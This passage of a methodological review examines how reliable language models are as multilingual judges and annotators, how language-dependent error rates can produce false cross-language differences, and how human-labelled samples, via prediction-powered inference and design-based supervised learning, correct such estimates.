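| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The models rank in almost the same order in all three languages. The top two swap places in Finnish and tie in Hungarian, where the bottom two also swap. Kendall correlations calculated from these averages are between 0.8 and 0.9 for every pair of languages. The paper gives two conflicting correlations for Finnish and Hungarian, −0.17 in the text and 0.28 in the appendix.

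Even a real change in ranking would be hard to interpret because the conversations are not translations of each other. A model might have written a less coherent conversation in Estonian, in which case a lower score would be correct. The study is reasonable evidence that GPT-5-mini ranks models by grammar and fluency in a similar order across the three languages, but not that it fails at judging coherence.

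### Translating the instructions or the text

A researcher who uses a judge for Swahili answers can write its instructions in English or in Swahili, or have the answers translated into English. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting, including these. They tested four open judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B) across 27 languages and four tasks, and collected over a million scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

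In their analysis, the choice of judge accounts for 8.7% of the variation in scores, language for 4.3%, and the type of prompt for 1.2%. The combination of judge and prompt accounts for a further 5.6%, so a prompt that raises one judge's scores may lower another's.

For machine translation alone, language accounts for 32.5%. But this falls to 3.0% without SSA-MTE, the only one of the 13 datasets that uses translations by real systems instead of reference answers. Most of the language effect in machine translation probably reflects translations that were actually better in some languages than in others.

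Translating the instructions raised Gemma's scores by an average of 0.83 points but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. The judges were mostly scoring reference answers, so a higher score was usually better.

Gemma's gain was measured against a plain English prompt, with which it gave strangely low scores, such as an average of 2.29 for correct answers to questions. With every other type of prompt, including some in English, its scores were in the same range as those of the other judges. The gain is therefore weak evidence for translating prompts, since Gemma may have needed a different prompt rather than a translated one.

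Aya's scores fell most in Yoruba (by 2.16 points), Hausa (1.56) and Swahili (1.20). Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of the drop. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because scores also fell by 1.19 points in Persian, where the instructions were checked.

Agreement with human ratings is a better test of a judge than the size of its scores. SSA-MTE contains human ratings of 12,565 translations involving 11 African languages. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with those ratings.

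| Prompt | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, casting the judge as a professional translator | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| English, with a reminder not to penalise other languages | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions translated | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Text translated into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation and Aya its lowest, and made little difference to Qwen. Telling the judge to act as an expert was the safest choice across the four models.

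Every judge did worse when it translated the text into English and then scored it in the same reply than it did with either English prompt. This result may not apply to other tasks, because these judges were rating translations. Turning a clumsy Hausa sentence back into English can remove the awkward grammar and wrong terms that a human rater would penalise. Translating first might do less harm when the judge only checks whether an answer is factually correct.

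Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they had human ratings outside English only for translation, so their results for summaries, questions and mathematics in other languages were not checked against human judgments. They also note that reference answers score close to the maximum on some tasks, which leaves little room for scores to differ between prompts, and that closed models may behave differently.

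Two other studies suggest that newer judges are less sensitive to the language of the instructions. When Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions into 22 languages, its accuracy on the exam answers went from 89.4% to 89.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Its choices between two answers and its ratings did not clearly change either. The translated prompts did use 14% to 39% more tokens. Chung and Freienthal found that Estonian instructions changed GPT-5-mini's average scores by at most 0.11 points.

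English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but for a smaller open judge, as for a small labeller, both the English and the target-language instructions need to be tested against human ratings.

### Voting

If a judge's mistakes vary by language or by model, a majority vote might cancel them out. Fu and Liu had Aya, Llama and Qwen vote on each answer and report that this improves consistency, but they compare the vote with the least consistent of the three models. The vote had a higher kappa than the most consistent model in only two of ten comparisons, those for yes/no verdicts on conversations and on summaries.

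The vote did beat the average of the three models in seven of the ten, so it offers some protection to a researcher who doesn't know which model to choose. A small set of human ratings would probably be more useful, since it could identify the best judge. Fu and Liu don't report the vote's accuracy, and their kappas have the same problem with lopsided labels as before.

Voting across languages is riskier. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B translate each item into several languages, judge every version, and take the majority verdict. Half of the answers being judged were wrong, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table compares the vote with a single verdict and with a method in which the judge sees its conflicting verdicts and its reasons for them, then decides again.

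| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Second look at the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

On two tests, the vote reduced a mediocre judge's performance to chance. A likely reason is that the model made its own translations. For example, if an item asks what "it" refers to, translating the item into a language with grammatical gender can reveal or change the answer. Adding more bad translations then makes the majority verdict less accurate.

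The second look worked better. It also raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two to three points on the two tests where Fu and Lu tried them. Part of the benefit comes from repeating the judgment, since asking Qwen to reconsider in one language also helped on all five tests in the table, though less. The method takes a lot of computation because each item needs several translations and up to three rounds of judging.

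### Consistent but wrong

Fu and Lu's results also show that a judge can become more consistent across languages while becoming less accurate. When they let the judge continue beyond three rounds, its verdicts in different languages kept growing more alike, but its accuracy fell because it resolved more of the disagreements between languages in favour of the wrong verdict.

Prompts showed the same pattern. Among those that Mehrabi and colleagues used for both translation and summaries, the one that called for translating the text first gave the most stable scores across languages but had the lowest average correlation with human ratings. A judge that misses the differences people care about can easily give stable scores.

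*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case of a judge that was consistent across runs but rarely matched human annotators. The judge marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities and assigned each passage to a category. Across three runs on the same Hausa stories, the passages it marked in one run matched those in another with an F1 of 0.82. Against the passages people had marked, its F1 was 0.08 for exact matches and 0.20 with partial credit for overlaps. The human annotators also agreed with each other much less than the judge's runs did, so some of the mismatch may come from the difficulty of the task.

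*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested whether six inexpensive judges changed their verdicts on customer-support conversations when the scoring rules were in Korean instead of English. The study had no human labels, so it could not establish which version of the rules gave better verdicts. When the verdicts differ, a researcher knows that at least one version is producing errors, but needs Korean speakers to find out which one to use.

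## What language-dependent errors do to findings and how human labels correct them

A model that mislabels more texts in one language than in another can make two countries look different when they are the same. The size of the false difference depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity in each language. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of truly positive texts that the model labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative texts that it labels negative.

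### How errors create false differences

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of posts about migration are hostile. The model's hostile pile contains the hostile posts it caught and the harmless posts it flagged by mistake. Adding the two gives the share it reports:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

In an invented example, the true share of positives is 20% in both English and Swahili. The model's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95 in English, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 in Swahili.

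English: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.22

Swahili: 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.27

Hostility now appears to be five points more common in Swahili. Labelling more posts makes this worse, because the false difference stays the same while the margin of error shrinks. With 1,000 posts in each language, the difference is already statistically significant.

The same error rates can also reverse or hide a real difference. If 15% of the Swahili posts were hostile, the model would label 24% as hostile, more than the 22% in English. If about 12% were hostile, the model would label 22% as hostile in both languages.

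Equal error rates do less harm. Subtracting the formula for one language from the formula for the other gives

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If the error rates in both languages were the same as in English, a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 8.5, but a difference of zero would stay at zero.

Accuracy alone does not show how large the bias is. The model in the example is 83% accurate in Swahili and overstates hostility by seven percentage points. A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 would be 84% accurate and give the true rate of 20%, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out.

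A model can also distort a share by refusing to label some texts. Desai and colleagues describe a study that discarded data that triggered a content filter. If a model refused to label half of the hostile Swahili posts and labelled everything else correctly, the reported share of hostile posts would fall from 20% to 11%.

### Why English error rates cannot correct another language

Rearranging the first formula recovers the true share:

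true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

English: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20

Swahili: (0.27 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.20

A researcher with a validation sample only in English would have to use the English rates for both languages. The corrected Swahili share would then be (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 26%. The corrected English share is 20%, so the correction would widen the false difference from five points to six.

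Even similar models can differ greatly in how much worse they perform outside English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes three judges with 8 billion parameters, all trained on English examples. In English, their scores correlated with the test's reference scores at 0.83 to 0.86. In Spanish, two of them reached about 0.77, while the third, based on Llama 3.1, fell to 0.45. On a scale from 1 to 5, its typical error was about 0.9 points in English and 2.0 in Spanish. It did better in Basque than in Spanish, although far more text exists in Spanish.

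### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* shows how often such errors change a study's result. Baumann and colleagues took 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as the hypothesis that British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test once with the gold labels and once with each set of model labels, and compared which differences were statistically significant.

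| Source of labels | False effect found | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk of 31% gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it is not an estimate of the share of published findings that are wrong.

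Random labels rarely produced a false effect, because random errors fall about equally on both groups. GPT-4o produced a false effect in 26% of the cases without a real one, probably because its errors often fell more heavily on one group, as in the Swahili example. Larger models missed fewer real effects but found false ones about as often as the smallest model. The newest of the 18 models date from 2025. Models from 2026 should miss fewer real effects, but these results give less reason to expect fewer false ones.

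Under this measure, a p-value of 0.06 from the gold labels and 0.04 from the model's labels counts as a false effect, though the two results are nearly the same. Error rates came close to 70% when the p-value was near the usual threshold of 0.05, but they remained substantial well away from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed more.

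Human labels helped most against false effects. Using 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found a false effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of error was about 20%. But the human labels came from the same set that defined the right answer, so they contained no errors by design. Real annotators make mistakes, so their advantage would be smaller.

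The paper's experiments do not compare languages. Its list of tasks does not give the language of the texts, and many of the sources are British or American. Its analysis of what predicts a wrong conclusion covers the task, the model and the prompt, but not the language. If a model's errors differ between two parties' manifestos, they could easily differ more between Swahili and English posts, but nobody has measured this on a similar scale.

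### Newer models and disputed labels

Nakamura and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion with models up to GPT-5.5. They argue that models and attentive human coders are "observationally equivalent", meaning that models agree with coders about as often as coders agree with each other, and both have difficulty with the same texts. On the tasks where coders agreed more, the models matched a coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed about the text and 66% when they did not. The models also agreed with the coders more than a group of 165 crowd workers did.

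This is consistent with the experiments by Baumann and colleagues. A model that was 83% accurate in Swahili might agree with Swahili speakers as often as they agree with each other and still create the false five-point difference. The study by Nakamura and colleagues, with 100 texts per task, was also too small to measure how error rates differ between groups of texts.

The study provides little evidence about other languages either. Some of its sources come from outside the English-speaking world, including medieval Islamic advice to rulers and village assemblies in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but the models and coders worked from translations. It also uses survey answers from ten countries in the Americas and Western Europe but doesn't state their language.

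Its doubts about gold labels do matter for any correction, because the usual methods treat the human label as right. For texts with more than one defensible label, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating a range by counting all the ambiguous texts first as negative, then as positive. They tried this on United Nations speeches to study which countries present climate change as a security threat. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. An estimated effect could change sign depending on how they classified such passages.

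If a codebook written with English examples leaves more posts ambiguous in Swahili, the range will be wider in Swahili. A precise correction towards one annotator's reading would hide that uncertainty.

### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects a result without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. For a simple share, the correction is a subtraction. The model labels all 10,000 Swahili posts and marks 27% of them as hostile. Swahili speakers label 200 posts chosen at random and mark 42 as hostile, or 21%. The model marked 55 of the same 200 posts as hostile, or 27.5%. It overstated the share in the sample by 6.5 points, so the researcher subtracts 6.5 points from 27% and gets 20.5%.

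Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a similar method for regressions, called design-based supervised learning (DSL). It has four steps:

1. Divide the texts at random into groups, for example five.
2. For each group, use the human-labelled texts in the other groups to train a program that predicts the human label. The program can use the language model's label and other facts about the text, such as its date.
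3. Give each text a corrected value. For a text without a human label, this is the prediction. For a text with one, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

The division in step 3 weights each checked text to represent unchecked ones as well. If people label 200 of 10,000 posts, each post has a 0.02 probability of selection, so each labeled post represents 50 posts. Suppose the program predicts 0.6 for a post and the annotator labels it not hostile (0). Its corrected value is 0.6 − 0.6 / 0.02 = −29.4. Across many posts, the corrections average out to the right amount, even though a value like −29.4 makes no sense as a label for a single post.

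Correcting findings with human labels works even if the model's labels are badly biased, provided that the researcher knows each text's probability of being selected for human labeling and none is zero. A project that checks only English posts breaks this rule, because its Swahili posts have no chance of being selected. The probabilities may differ between languages, so a team can check one in 50 Swahili posts and one in 5,000 English ones. But annotators must label every selected post. If they skip the confusing ones, or the researcher drops posts on which they disagree, the sample will probably make the model look better than it is.

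Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. The table shows four tasks in which they estimated how common each category was, using 100 human labels and Flan-UL2, an older open model. The last three columns give the typical error in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model labels only | Human labels only | Both, with DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
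| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time, so a researcher would have been too sure of the result. With DSL, the intervals contained it 94% of the time. On misinformation, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share.

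The correction was little better than using the 100 human labels alone, especially when the model was poor. For toxicity and hate speech, the model's labels added almost nothing. In a language where the model labels badly, DSL would mainly protect the researcher from the model's errors, and most of the information would come from the annotators.

That also explains a drawback Baumann and colleagues found in such corrections. DSL and a related method greatly reduced the number of false effects, but they missed real effects up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mix of human and model labels did. With few human labels, a confidence interval that reflects the true uncertainty is wide, and a small effect may be indistinguishable from zero.

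Egami and colleagues warn that DSL can be sensitive to errors in the human labels, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) is about this problem.

### What the alternative annotator test adds

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses the narrower question of whether a model is an acceptable substitute for another annotator. Its test needs at least three people to label the same random sample. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each agree with the others.

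Suppose two annotators label a post hostile, a third labels it neutral, and the model labels it hostile. When the third annotator is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and the third matches neither, so the model wins. When the first annotator is left out, the model and the first annotator each match one of the remaining two, and this tie counts in favour of both.

The test calculates the share of posts on which the model and the person each did at least as well as the other. It then subtracts the allowance for cost from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If an expert did at least as well as the model on 90% of the posts, the model would need to do at least as well as the expert on significantly more than 70%. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in this way.

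On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test with some type of prompt. Results varied within a dataset, as with summary ratings, where most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. The test often needed only 50 to 100 items with an allowance of 0.2, and 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

A model that passes the test can still produce false differences between languages. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that models that passed could still lead to wrong conclusions. The test measures how often a model disagrees with people, not whether its mistakes add or remove hostile labels. A model could pass separately in English and Swahili and still produce a false difference, such as 22% hostile in one and 27% in the other. The test is most useful for excluding unsuitable models before a study begins. A study that compares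 languages still needs human labels to correct its results.

### How many human labels each language needs

The number depends on how precise the result must be. For a 95% margin of error, the approximate formula is

number of labels = 1.96² × variance / margin²

If people do all the labelling and the true share is 20%, the variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so a margin of error of five percentage points requires about 250 labels.

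With a correction such as DSL, the variance is the uncertainty that remains once the model's label is known. In the Swahili example, 55.6% of the posts the model flags are hostile, as are 6.8% of the posts it does not flag. The remaining variance is

0.27 × 0.556 × 0.444 + 0.73 × 0.068 × 0.932 = 0.113

The same calculation gives 0.052 in English. The table shows how many human labels each approach needs, assuming those labels are correct and the model has labelled a very large number of posts.

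| Margin of error | People only | With the model, English | With the model, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 250 | 80 | 170 |
| ±3 points | 680 | 220 | 480 |
| ±2 points | 1,540 | 500 | 1,090 |

Comparing two languages takes more labels, because the uncertainty in both estimates adds to the uncertainty in the difference. A margin of error of five points on the difference requires about 160 labels in English and 350 in Swahili. With that many labels, the study would detect a true difference of five points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly 330 labels in English and 710 in Swahili.

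These figures assume one label per post, so having three people label each post would triple the work. For the published study in which people checked 50 of the 68,000 posts, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a share of 20% estimated from the human labels.

Errors are harder to correct when a category is rare. If 5% of the posts are hostile, a random sample of 200 contains about ten hostile ones, too few for a useful estimate of the model's sensitivity. DSL allows a researcher to check a larger share of the posts the model flagged, as long as each post's probability of being selected is known. Baumann and colleagues tried two ways of using the model's confidence to choose texts for human labeling, but these made little difference compared with how the researcher used the labels.

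### When human labels are hardest to get

In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) objects that the correction is circular. Researchers often use a model because they cannot get good human labels in several languages, but DSL requires those labels.

The objection is largely right, and the figures in the table strengthen it. For a margin of five points, the model reduces the number of human labels needed by about two thirds in English but only about a third in Swahili, so it saves less work in the language where annotators are harder to find. Zaghouani suggests dividing the validation sample so that it includes enough texts from culturally distinctive categories. This makes better use of the labels a team can get, but the team still has to find annotators to produce them.

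Without human labels in the language, a researcher can only guess at a range for the true share. Suppose the model reports 27%, and it seems safe to assume that sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.80 and 0.95. The true share could then be between 9% and 34%. Error rates from a related language might narrow the range, but the Spanish and Basque results show that guessing which languages a model handles alike is risky.

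A study of whether hostility in Swahili posts rose between two years does not need to assume that the model works equally well in Swahili and English. If the error rates in the example stayed the same, a true rise of ten points would show up as six, and the labels would show no rise if there was none. The researcher would have to use the same version of the model for both years and check that new slang had not changed its error rates.

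When estimating a single share in one language, it may be simplest not to use the model. A Swahili speaker can estimate the share to within five percentage points by labeling 250 randomly chosen posts, and using the model would reduce that number by only about 80.
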